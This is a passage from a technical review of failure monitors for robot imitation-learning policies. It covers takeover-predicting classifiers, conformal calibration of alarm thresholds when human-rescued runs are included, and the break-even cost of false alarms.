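Liu and colleagues chose three classes because interventions and failures often occur in similar states. With two classes, the engineer would have to label the takeover steps either normal or failing. Labeling them normal would require the classifier to treat a gripper beside the handle as failing at step 139 and normal at step 140. Labeling them failing would teach it that the person's successful grasp at step 210 is a failure. A third class avoids both problems. The group says the third class also made the classifier more accurate, but reports no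 comparison with a two-class version.

The third class helps little with recoveries that take the robot far from the demonstrations, because the OOD check comes first. If the new policy backs up through a position that no demonstrator visited, the monitor signals for help before the classifier can affect the decision.

### Agreement with human takeovers

The group tested the monitor on two simulated tasks, nut assembly and threading, and two real ones, coffee pod packing and gear assembly. In the first round, people watched every run to supply the labels. In the next two rounds, they watched only when the monitor alerted them, and then decided whether to step in.

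The comparison included three earlier methods. MoMaRT trains a network to reproduce normal images and flags images that the network reproduces poorly. PATO looks for disagreement among several policies and among predicted futures. ThriftyDAgger also uses disagreement among policies, along with a learned estimate of risk.

The group had a person supervise separate runs, then applied each monitor to the recordings to compare its alarms with the person's judgment. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of steps that both the person and the monitor mark as failing, divided by the number that either marks. Distance to closest intervention (DCI) is the average gap in time between the monitor's alarms and the nearest takeovers, measured in both directions. A good monitor has a high IOU and a low DCI.

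| Task | Success in round 3, 2023 monitor | Success in round 3, ThriftyDAgger | IOU, 2023 monitor (best of the others) | DCI, 2023 monitor (best of the others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 100.0% | 88.1% | 0.279 (0.153) | 89.1 (94.7) |
| Threading | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0.317 (0.078) | 30.1 (47.1) |
| Coffee pod packing | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.205 (0.103) | 37.7 (47.9) |
| Gear assembly | 82.9% | 70.0% | 0.255 (0.197) | 23.5 (27.9) |

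The success rates include human help. The new monitor did best on every measure, but its IOU of 0.2 to 0.3 means that most of the marked steps were marked by either the monitor or the person, not both.

Some of that disagreement may be desirable. The group doesn't say whether the person's "failing" steps are the takeover or the steps before it. If they are the takeover, a monitor that flagged only steps 120–139 of the cup run would have an IOU of zero, even though it had caught the whole mistake before the person reacted. A monitor that flagged steps 120–159 would score 20/100, or 0.2. DCI is fairer to early alarms because it takes into account how close a miss is, but the average gap on nut assembly was still 89 steps.

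Only one person took part in each task, and of the four methods, only the classifier learned from human takeovers. The scores therefore show that it can learn when a particular operator steps in, but not that its predictions would match a more patient operator's decisions or that the original operator was right to step in.

### What happens when two alarms are joined

Liu kept the three classes in Sirius-Fleet but gave each task its own classifier. After each round, each classifier trains further on only the latest data, so that its labels reflect what people currently consider risky. The 2023 monitor retrains on data from every round, including mistakes that the policy may have stopped making. Sirius-Fleet avoids this, but its classifiers may gradually get worse at detecting mistakes that didn't come up in the last round.

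Both systems log a bad grasp as normal operation if the monitor misses it after the first round and no one checks how the run ended.

Liu ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, and measured how well the alarms overlapped with human takeovers on five simulated tasks. The last column below shows the combined figure calculated as if the two alarms caught takeovers independently.

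| Task | OOD check only | Classifier only | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Move object from counter to cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| Turn off microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Turn off sink faucet | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Open double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% | 79.0% |

The combination did best on every task, which Liu takes as evidence that both alarms are essential. But if overlap means the share of takeover steps that the monitor also flags, adding a second alarm can't lower it, and a monitor that flagged every step would score 100%.

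The two alarms clearly don't just repeat each other, but the result is harder to interpret because a second alarm that went off at random, with the same hit rate, would have produced almost the same table. For the coffee mug, the OOD check misses 14.9% of the takeovers and the classifier misses 13.0%. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1.9% of the takeovers, so together they would catch 98.1%. The actual combined figures are all within about three points of those calculated this way.

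The ablation doesn't report false alarms, which would settle the matter. Liu's paper does mark individual alarms as necessary or unnecessary for one run. The classifier caught all three problems that led a person to step in, and raised one unnecessary alarm as the robot moved normally toward the object. The OOD check caught two of the three and raised an unnecessary alarm after the robot had already grasped the object. The 2023 test was stricter about false alarms, because each one adds to the union and lowers the IOU.

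Another measure, return on human effort, indirectly reflects the burden on people. It is the success rate divided by 1 + H/T, where H is the amount of human involvement and T is the total number of steps. Sirius-Fleet's score of 0.5 in the fully supervised first round suggests that H includes time spent watching. If so, people were involved for about 38% of the time in simulation by the third round and 24% on the real robots. The share of that time spent on needless alarms is unknown.

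### When the policy reaches an "intervention" state

During training, "intervention" means that a person has control. The label can't be literally true when the monitor is running, because the policy has control then. The classifier has found a state where an earlier policy needed help. The current policy may have learned to handle that state, or it may be about to fail there too.

Suppose the retrained policy has just missed the cup and the state passes the OOD check. The classifier gives a probability of 0.35 for failure, 0.45 for intervention and 0.20 for normal running, and all the imagined futures look the same. Whether this raises an alarm depends on how the engineer uses the three numbers:

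| Alarm rule | Value to compare with 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of futures in which failure is the likeliest class | 0 | No alarm |
| Average probability of failure | 0.35 | No alarm |
| Failure and intervention added together | 0.80 | Alarm |
| Failure compared with normal running only | 0.35/0.55 ≈ 0.64 | Alarm |

The description of the 2023 monitor fits either of the first two rules, and neither would raise an alarm for this miss, even though the classifier gives only a one-in-five probability that the state is normal. Adding the probabilities of the two suspicious classes would catch the miss, but it would also bring back needless alarms for every recovery the policy has learned. The last rule drops the class that can't apply and picks whichever of the other two fits better.

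The numbers aren't the real chances of failure either, because training used equal amounts of each class. In the 10,000-step log from earlier, ordinary autonomous steps outnumber pre-intervention steps by 11 to 1. With that ratio restored, the chance that this state is pre-intervention rather than ordinary is 0.35/(0.35 + 11 × 0.20), or about 14%. The 0.6 threshold is a setting to tune on held-out runs, not a 60% risk.

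The classifier can use recent states and actions, as well as the current state, to help tell a repeated mistake from a recovery. "Intervention" should become more likely if the policy starts to back up as the person did, and "failure" should become more likely if the policy lifts the arm as though it were holding the cup. But the classifier might also learn to recognise the way people move the arm, which would be useless when the policy is in control. An engineer could check for this by testing the classifier on recoveries that the policy made alone.

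*ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2025) uses labels from the supervisor instead of guessing what a takeover meant. The robot repeats a recorded movement and pauses when its risk score exceeds 0.5, and the supervisor then labels the situation safe or risky. The score is μ + σ, cut off at 0 and 1, where μ is the risk predicted from labelled images and σ is the model's uncertainty. For example, a new situation with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.6 scores 0.7, so the robot pauses. If the supervisor labels it safe, σ falls for similar images and the robot can continue next time.

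The model also receives the time within the movement, so it can learn that an open door is risky at the start but not later. This would not be enough to judge a retry, because the robot follows a fixed path and never retries. Still, the answer "safe" records that a person looked at this unfamiliar state and saw no problem, which a takeover log does not record.

### How much a takeover can teach

People can also get more from the takeover record without asking more questions. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) trained a monitor for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. They labeled the time from 1.5 seconds before each takeover until 3 seconds after it began as a mistake. They left the 3.5 seconds before that out of the mistake detector's training and treated the later part of a long takeover as normal. This roughly separates the correction from the recovery. They didn't use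 the record of who was in control directly as the label, because people react late and the actions during a takeover are the person's, not the robot's.

Adding these labels to a smaller set of hand-marked mistakes raised average precision from 0.38 to 0.82. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over settings from strict to lenient. With both monitors set to flag 5% of normal frames, the share of mistakes caught before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%. The median warning time rose from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds.

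Sa and colleagues point out that the test labels also came from takeovers, so average precision measures agreement with the operator rather than with an independent definition of failure. The false-alarm setting is also less strict than it sounds. The monitor checks two frames a second, so a typical 73-second run would have about seven false frames. If those frames were scattered, a robot that stopped at each one would seldom finish a run without a false stop.

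Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to react to stalled progress rather than to one bad action, which also limits what any classifier can learn from a single moment. The 2023 classifier's short history may capture some of this, and ValueFormer uses the previous eight seconds.

Predicting takeovers is also difficult with language-model agents. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks, then trained models to predict the steps where a person would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a program that always predicts no intervention. The model's other scores imply that it caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test set and raised 8 false alarms.

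The reasons people gave help explain the low hit rate. Some corrected errors or got the agent out of a loop, but others had only just realised which brand of toothpaste they wanted. In such cases, nothing was wrong with the page or the agent's action. Guo and colleagues also found that some users nearly always handed control back while others kept it to the end. A monitor trained to treat all these steps before a takeover as failures would learn the users' habits as well as the agent's mistakes.

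### Labels that change with the policy

A fixed label can become wrong when the policy improves. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe AIM, which compares the person's recorded action with what the current policy would do in the same state. It learns a value Q(s, a), which is high when a person would probably want to step in. The main part of its training loss is

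E[(Q(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²]

where a_h is the human action, a_r is the current policy's action, and f is 1 if they differ by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise. The first term pulls the value of the human action toward −1. The second pulls the value of the policy's action toward +1, but only while the two disagree.

In the cup example, the person responded to the miss by backing up. As long as the policy would push forward, AIM learns to ask for help there. Once the policy would back up too, f becomes 0 and AIM no longer has a reason to ask, without anyone relabelling the state. This fixes the main problem with the "intervention" class, whose labels still reflect what earlier policies needed. But as with AutoIntervene, the policy can agree with the person and still fail.

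Another part of the loss links the value at each step to the value at the next, so that a warning spreads back to the steps before a disagreement. Without it, success in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%. Teegavarapu and colleagues had to prevent this backward spread in their training method, which rewards the policy for actions people take during interventions. If that reward spread backward, it would also reward the mistakes that made people step in, and the policy could learn to repeat them.

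In the driving test, AIM scored 82%, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Both methods used about the same amount of expert data. However, the expert was a neural network, and when it supervised the first runs, it stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the policy's. AIM assumes almost the same rule, so the test suited it well. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study didn't behave that way, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no trials with people.

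### Finding the failing steps from the outcome

Labels can also come from sources other than takeovers. The *SAFE* classifier learns from how runs end, but it gives every step of a failed run the same label, so a normal reach for the cup before a miss is labeled as failure.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses the same outcome labels without assuming that the whole run was bad. The detector gives each step a score s, and training compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful one. The loss for each pair is

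max(0, m − max s_failed + max s_successful)

where m is the margin by which the failed run should score higher. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score, treats it as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

The first loss is particularly useful for recoveries. Suppose a successful run reaches a score of 0.6 when the gripper misses, before the policy backs up and gets the cup. A failed run with a similar miss reaches 0.7. With m = 1, the loss is 0.9, so training pushes the first score down and the second up. Because the misses look alike, the detector has to rely on some other difference, such as how long the trouble lasts or whether the robot has already tried twice. It can do this because its default version processes the run so far. Training a monitor on takeovers would not push it to separate recoveries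 that work from ones that don't.

The method improved balanced accuracy over giving every step the run's label by 19.4 points for one policy and 18.6 for another on a set of long simulated tasks. Most of the benefit came from the first loss. For one of the policies, balanced accuracy was 0.825 with the first loss alone, 0.579 with the second alone, and 0.843 with both. On a real robot doing unfamiliar kitchen tasks, the full method reached 0.972, compared with 0.878 for the better version of *SAFE*.

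These scores are for whole runs, so they don't show directly whether the detector marks the right steps. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) make this criticism and have people mark the step where each failed run goes wrong. To reduce the work, they first train a detector on automatic labels based on the policy's planned actions, then ask people to mark only the runs it is most uncertain about. Across three policies, this improved detection for whole runs and single steps.

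The automatic labels could be misleading for recoveries because they treat a sudden change of plan as a sign of failure, and a policy that backs up after a miss also changes its plan suddenly. The
 score also includes the size of the movements. If that term has a positive weight, a frozen robot gets a low failure score, although Ma and colleagues list freezing as one of the failures they want to catch. If the weight is negative, wild movements score low instead. The human labels may correct some of this if the selected runs include recoveries.

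Learning from outcomes requires letting some runs fail without help, which the 2023 monitor was designed to avoid. On real robots, people tend to cut those runs short. In the robot tests of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the operator ended failing attempts early, so only 9% to 14% of their frames, or about two seconds, came after the failure began. In simulation, where failed runs continued to the time limit, 64% to 66% of their frames came after the failure began.

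Detectors trained on equally few runs did much better in simulation. Their median scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 for two tasks on the real robot. Guessing would score 0.5. The paper attributes the difference to how much of each failure the recordings contain. The simulated and real tests differed in other ways too, but two seconds of recording is very little from which to learn what a failed retry looks like.

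## Setting the alarm threshold when some runs were rescued

Engineers usually set a monitor's alarm threshold using the scores of successful runs. Once people start correcting the policy, some of those runs succeed only because a person intervened. Counting these rescued runs as successes can stop the monitor from reporting the failures that people had to fix.

### How conformal calibration works

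Several of the monitors described so far set their thresholds by conformal calibration. The simplest version works like this:

1. Choose α, the highest false-alarm rate you will accept.
2. Collect n successful runs that played no part in building the monitor. Give each run one score, such as the highest it reached at any step.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
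4. Raise an alarm if a new run's score goes above that value.

With 50 runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th-smallest score. A new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or about 3.9%. This holds for any distribution of scores, but we can't infer from it how many failures the monitor will catch.

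The 3.9% is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs the engineer might have collected. About 28% of those sets would give a threshold that flags more than 5% of successes, and about 3% would give one that flags more than 10%.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new runs could swap places without changing any of the probabilities. Interventions break this assumption because a person produced part of each rescued run. Retraining also breaks it by changing the policy's behaviour and, in some monitors, the encoder.

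An alarm threshold calibrated under one set of conditions can fail completely under another. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, calibrated several detectors on 50 successful runs of a simulated box-closing task. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked flagged 2% to 5% of successes under the original conditions. When the researchers changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but all three detectors flagged every success. STAC, which checks whether the policy's successive plans agree, flagged 6% of successes before the change and 7% after it.

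### What ten rescued runs do to the threshold

Suppose an engineer has 50 clean successes at the cup task and 10 rescued runs. The cup reached the shelf in all 60, so the engineer calibrates on all of them. The rescued runs include missed grasps, and each scores higher than any clean run. The rank is now 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, which rounds up to 58, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score among the rescued runs.

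Suppose the clean runs score 1 to 50 and the rescued runs score 61 to 70. Including the rescued runs raises the threshold from 49 to 68. If failing runs are equally likely to score anywhere from 55 to 75, the monitor catches all of them at the old threshold but only 35% at the new one. At the new threshold, it also raises no alarm on eight of the ten runs that a person had to rescue.

Even two rescued runs among 52 would cause a problem, because the threshold is the 51st-smallest score, which would be the lower of the two rescued scores.

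Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analysed this kind of mistake in general. They prove that if the calibration set contains n₀ normal cases and n₁ abnormal ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of abnormal cases that score at or below the threshold. In the cup example F is 0.8, so the limit is 0.05 − (10/51) × 0.15, or about 2.1%. The mistake is therefore easy to overlook. An engineer who checks only false alarms will see the monitor improve.

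Rescued runs can also score lower than clean ones. STAC adds up its scores over a run, and the operators in the *RaC* experiments stop a run as soon as the intervention ends, so a rescued run may have a small total because it was short. If all ten rescued runs scored below the clean ones, the threshold would be the 48th-smallest clean score and the false-alarm rate would rise from 3.9% to 5.9%, which is a much smaller problem than missing most failures.

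### Which runs to leave out

The obvious fix, leaving out every run in which someone took over, can also go wrong because people sometimes take over when the policy would have recovered by itself. Suppose the policy would have recovered in five of the ten rescued runs, but those five would still have scored above the clean runs. The policy could then have completed 55 runs without help. A threshold based on the 50 clean runs flags six of those 55, or 11%, although the engineer was aiming for 5%.

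The error can grow with each recalibration if people take over at every alarm. A threshold that flags 5% of would-be successes removes the highest-scoring 5% from the next calibration set. The next threshold, set at the 95th percentile of what remains, flags nearly 10% of would-be successes. If the policy and its scores stay the same, the fifth threshold flags about 23%. To prevent this, the engineer has to let some flagged runs continue and include those that succeed in the calibration set.

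Bashari and colleagues found the same problem when they removed the highest scores from a calibration set. They propose instead that a person check the highest-scoring cases and remove only those that are abnormal. They suggest that around 50 checks can be enough.

For a robot, the person would have to judge whether the policy could have finished the task without help, and this is often impossible to tell from a recording. In simulation, the engineer can restart the policy several times from the moment of takeover, as in the *RoboRecover* tests.

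Unassisted runs need checking as well. Agia and colleagues left successful runs out of the calibration set if the robot behaved unacceptably, such as by making jittery movements. They give the example of a robot that closes the box but damages the lids. If the calibration set included such a run, the monitor might not flag similar damage later. But if an engineer treated every missed grasp as unacceptable, the set would contain no successful retries, and the monitor would flag them again.

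### A separate threshold for recoveries

Another option is to use one threshold for ordinary running and another for recoveries. Each run then gets two scores, the highest it reached in each phase. The recovery threshold should be set using only recoveries that the policy completed without help. The monitor could then apply a lower threshold to an ordinary reach for the cup and allow higher scores while the policy backs up.

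Each group needs at least 19 runs at α = 0.05. With 18, the rank is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. With 19, the threshold is the highest score in the group, so a single unusual run can determine it. About one in seven sets of 19 runs would give a threshold that flags more than 10% of good recoveries.

Robot experiments often fall short of this minimum. Agia and colleagues calibrated on 10 successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair under a table. With 10 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that the ranking method can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%. STAC raised one false alarm in 10 successful test runs, about what one would expect.

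Collecting enough recoveries takes longer as the policy improves. In the earlier cup calculation, 43% of successful runs contained a recovery, so the engineer would need about 45 successes to collect 19 recoveries. If the policy grasped the cup on 90% of attempts, only 9% of successes would contain a recovery, and the engineer would need about 210.

A run with a recovery also has two chances to cause a false alarm, so its false-alarm rate can reach 10% even if each threshold's rate is only 5%. Setting α to 0.025 for each phase would bring the total back to 5%, but each group would then need at least 39 runs.

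The harder problem is knowing which phase the robot is in. An intervention log shows when a person was in control, but nothing records when the policy backs up by itself. The monitor can't use a high novelty score as a sign of recovery, because every unfamiliar state would then get the more lenient threshold. A better sign might be that the gripper has closed completely, with nothing between its fingers, and the arm has started to move back. If the arm lifts instead, the strict threshold should still apply.

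Even this would sometimes fail, since some policies make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. It would be sensible to use the strict threshold whenever the phase is unclear and to limit how long the lenient one can apply.

FAIL-Detect's time-varying threshold doesn't solve this problem because it varies only with the time step. If a robot spends 60 steps on a retry, it will be reaching for the cup when the threshold is set for carrying it. The separate thresholds that Xu and colleagues used for changed conditions don't solve it either, because the engineer has to choose one before the run starts.

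### Why demonstrations make a poor calibration set

Agia and colleagues report that false alarms increased significantly when they calibrated STAC, one part of their monitor Sentinel, on the original demonstrations. Agia's 2026 thesis repeats the finding, but neither source gives a figure. The demonstrations would otherwise be convenient for calibration, since they already exist and contain no rescues.

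They attribute this to distribution shift, which tends to raise the scores of even the policy's successful runs above those of the demonstrations. Suppose the disagreement between successive plans averages 1.0 per check on demonstrations and 1.2 on the policy's successful runs. After 20 checks, the totals are 20 and 24, so a threshold of 22 would flag a typical successful run but not a typical demonstration.

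The same argument applies to the human-controlled part of a rescued run, because the person chooses which states the robot visits. A threshold calibrated on those steps reflects the policy's plans under human control, so it is of little use for judging the policy when it runs alone.

The size of the problem probably depends on the score. AutoIntervene also calibrates on demonstrations, but it interrupted no normal runs in its box-packing test. Without a figure for STAC, it is hard to say how unusual that result is. Calibrating on successful runs of the current policy is still safer.

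### Adding harder successes

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the effect of including runs under more difficult conditions in the calibration set. They started with the *SAFE* failure classifier, which reads a policy's internal features. They then changed the scene, the instruction, or both, for example by adding objects, cluttering the background or rewording the instruction. They ran the same policy again under these changes and recorded whether it succeeded.

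Adding these runs tests a related question, even though no human corrected or rescued the robot in them. An engineer who adds successful retries to a calibration set is also adding successes that probably have high scores.

The group compared four configurations: the original *SAFE* method, new runs in the classifier's training data only, new runs in the calibration set only, and new runs in both. They used two policies in simulation and two on a real robot. The table shows F1 scores at α = 0.05. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

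| Policy and setting | Original | Calibration changed | Training changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.890 | 0.914 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.856 | 0.809 | 0.929 | 0.863 |
| π0, real robot | 0.153 | 0.128 | 0.413 | 0.244 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Changing only the calibration set lowered F1 in all four settings, and did so again at α = 0.02, probably because the harder successes had high scores and raised the threshold, so the monitor missed more failures. At a small α, the few highest scores determine the threshold, as they do in the rescued-run example. Training the classifier on the changed conditions worked much better, presumably because it could then learn which unfamiliar situations were harmless.

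Rajaprakash and colleagues give a more favourable account of the calibration change. Averaged over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, it raised F1 in every setting, by 0.004 to 0.040. But that average includes values of α that allow the monitor to flag half or more of all successful runs, which few people would want. On the real robot, a monitor that flagged every run would have had an average F1 of 0.73 for π0 and 0.77 for π0-FAST, while the monitor with the changed calibration set averaged 0.45 and 0.75.

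In all four settings, the calibration change also improved the area under the ROC curve, which plots failures caught against false alarms. But the group calculated the area from the thresholds they tested, so it can increase just because those thresholds cover a wider range of false-alarm rates.

The real-robot calibration sets were small, with 14 and 19 successes under the original conditions and 9 and 12 more under changed ones. By the simple ranking rule, 14 successes are too few for α = 0.05. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding the new runs does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change. They suggest that future systems could use alarms to call for human help and then add the interventions to the calibration data. An engineer who tried this would need to avoid counting the rescued runs as ordinary successes.

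### Older thresholds based on takeovers and budgets

Using interventions to set a threshold goes back at least to 2018. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained several neural networks to drive a car and measured how much their proposed actions varied, which they called the policy's doubt. The system recorded the doubt whenever a person took over, and the threshold was the average of the last quarter of the recorded values. The researchers used these later values because they came from policies closest to the final one.

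This treats a takeover as a sign of trouble, whereas calibrating on rescued runs treats the whole run as a success. Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold by starting the final policy in simulated driving situations on either side of it. When the policy started above the threshold, it had 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road 20 times as often as when it started below.

The threshold might still give late warnings. Because it is an average, doubt would have been below it at roughly half of the takeovers used to calculate it, if the values were spread evenly. Operators who wait longer before taking over would also tend to produce a higher threshold, if doubt rises as trouble develops. The group did not use the threshold to trigger alarms, but proposed that as future work.

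*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases its thresholds on how much help people can provide. The user chooses the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for an intervention. If the share is 1%, the system sets its novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of each score across all the states the policy has visited. Out of 10,000 recorded steps, each threshold would flag 100. Either one can trigger a request, so together they could flag up to 200.

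This controls the amount of work but not the false-alarm rate. If the policy fails often, its failing states go into the record and raise the thresholds. If it hardly ever fails, the system still requests help in the most unusual 1% of states. Cai and colleagues criticise having the engineer fix an uncertainty threshold in advance instead, because such a threshold can't adapt as the policy changes.

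ThriftyDAgger also uses a stricter risk threshold while a person is in control. The robot gets control back only when its estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited and its proposed action is close to the person's. Hoque and colleagues chose this rule to avoid frequent switching. This rule is easier to apply than a separate threshold for the policy's own recoveries, because it is always clear who is in control.

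## Deciding how to respond to an alarm during a recovery

After a monitor's threshold triggers an alarm, an operator still has to choose a response. Suppose the policy misses the cup, starts to back up and sets off an alarm. The operator could stop the run and reset the scene, take over, send the arm back to an earlier position, or let the policy finish its recovery. The choice should depend on the intervention value, which is how much stepping in would improve the expected outcome compared with letting the policy continue. The unfamiliarity of the state and the risk of failure don't measure this difference.

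### Unfamiliarity, risk and value

In the earlier cup calculation, the policy's chance of eventual success was 74% after one miss, 65% after two and 45% after three. Suppose a person who takes over succeeds 95% of the time, and that calling them is as bad as losing a quarter of a successful run. If the cup has rolled onto the floor, nobody can complete the run.

| Situation | Risk of failure if the policy continues | Success if a person takes over | Intervention value |
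|---|---|---|---|
| One miss | 26% | 95% | 0.95 − 0.74 − 0.25 = −0.04 |
| Two misses | 35% | 95% | 0.95 − 0.65 − 0.25 = +0.05 |
| Three misses | 55% | 95% | 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.25 = +0.25 |
| Cup on the floor | 100% | 0% | 0 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The gripper may look equally unfamiliar after each miss, so a monitor that relied on a novelty score would call the person every time. A monitor that called the person whenever the risk of failure exceeded 30% would handle the three misses correctly, but it would also call when the cup is on the floor, where failure is certain and the person can't help.

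Experiments on real robots show that unfamiliarity can be a poor sign of risk. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on six two-armed tasks. Three measured how unfamiliar the policy's embeddings were, and on average they flagged 41%, 53% and 65% of successful runs. TIDE, which compares the policy's latest plan with the one it made a step earlier, flagged 2% of successes and caught 92% of failures. The threshold may explain part of the gap, although TIDE used the same rule. That rule allowed one frame in a thousand to exceed the threshold, and a half-minute run at 30 frames per second has 900 frames.

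A policy can also be confident and wrong. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to predict what a simulated robot's camera should show if its planned actions were working, and turned the mismatch with the actual view into a risk score. A quarter of runs combined a high risk score with low uncertainty in the policy's plan, and these runs accounted for 48% of the failures. About 76% of those failures were still recoverable in time, but the automatic repair rescued only 31%. Even an accurate warning of failure doesn't guarantee that the available response will work.

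### Trying each response from the same state

In an ordinary run, only one response happens. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a simulator to find out what the others would have achieved. Their method, RESCUE, works like this:

1. Let the policy run normally, and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Restore a saved state and let the policy continue. Repeat this several times with small random disturbances to the arm's movements.
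3. Restore the same state again, but run a fixed recovery script before giving control back to the policy. The arm freezes, lowers and opens the gripper if the last gripper command calls for it, then retracts.
4. Count the successes for each response. A state is recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate is at least 50%.

They started with four branches for each state and response, and used 16 where the result was close. The estimate is conservative enough that two successes in four branches would not count as recoverable. In total, they collected 128,340 branches and 1,562 runs by two policies; 262 of the runs failed.

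One of the policies, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO tasks with altered conditions. Only 14 of those failures contained a state from which the policy could recover by continuing. When the script was also available, 34 contained a recoverable state. The median time of the last recoverable state was step 44 of 220 for continuing and step 64 for the script. The states and the policy were the same in both cases, so whether a state is recoverable depends on the response as well as the state. Neither response could rescue the remaining 32 failures, but a person might have rescued some of them.

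The script could also do worse than letting the policy continue. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, 50 of 51 failures contained a state from which the policy could recover by continuing, but only 43 contained one from which the script could recover. With more noise, the counts were 51 and 41 of 87 failures. An engineer who responds to every alarm with a scripted retreat could therefore replace recoveries that would have worked with retreats that fail.

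The chance of rescue doesn't always decline steadily. In 8 of the 20 failures the group examined more closely, the script's success rate changed over time in a way that a steady decline couldn't explain. A robot that is hard to rescue while its gripper is wedged against a cup might become easier to rescue once it pulls free.

### Working out how many false alarms are affordable

Stopping and resetting is the simplest response to analyse. Suppose a reset carries a penalty of 1 and each step a penalty of c. A run that is going to fail will need a reset anyway, so stopping it early avoids only the remaining steps. If failing runs last T_f steps and the alarm comes at step t_d, stopping reduces the total penalty by c(T_f − t_d).

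A false alarm has a higher cost because it replaces a run that would have succeeded with a reset and a fresh start. Let C be the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start if nobody intervenes. If the run would have finished at step T_s and the false alarm stops it at t_fa, the extra cost is 1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa).

Suppose a share p of runs fail, the monitor catches a share d of those failures, and f is its false-alarm rate. The savings equal the costs when

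p d c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) f [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, that run lasts 97 steps, so c is about 0.00103. They tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time, with these results:

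- 13.72% of runs failed, all at the 220-step limit.
- The monitor caught 87.9% of the failures, at step 133 on average. Each one saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets.
- False alarms came at step 62 on average, in runs that would have finished at step 116. C was 0.297, so each false alarm cost 1 + 0.297 − 0.056, or about 1.24 resets.

In 100 runs, this monitor catches about 12 failures and saves 1.08 resets. That offsets 0.87 false alarms among the 86 successful runs, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 1.01%. The actual rate was 7.25%, or about six false alarms, for a loss of 7.8 resets. For the other policy, π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

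Even a detector that recognised every failure at step 0 would not change this result much. It would save all 220 steps per failure, equivalent to 0.227 resets, or 3.1 resets in 100 runs. Each false alarm would still lose the equivalent of about 1.1 to 1.3 resets, depending on when it came and how long the interrupted run would have lasted. The detector would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 2.8% to 3.3%, or 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. These limits are low because failures are rare and the time each one wastes counts for much less than a reset.

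More frequent failures raise the acceptable false-alarm rate, but only to about 10% in the noisiest test, because restarting helps less when the new run is also likely to fail. The same monitor's false-alarm rate of 9.7% was below that limit, but it still lost more than it saved because it missed some failures and caught others late.

Sending alarms to the recovery script instead of a reset reduced losses by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but no real monitor clearly had lower losses than never intervening on the two LIBERO-Plus test sets. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise losses, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

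Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but cost favoured them in none of 15 comparisons with never intervening. One reason for the difference is that every failure ran to the time limit, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. A monitor that learned to rely on the step count would look accurate, but it would also tend to interrupt a policy that takes longer because it is retrying.

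### If a missed failure breaks something

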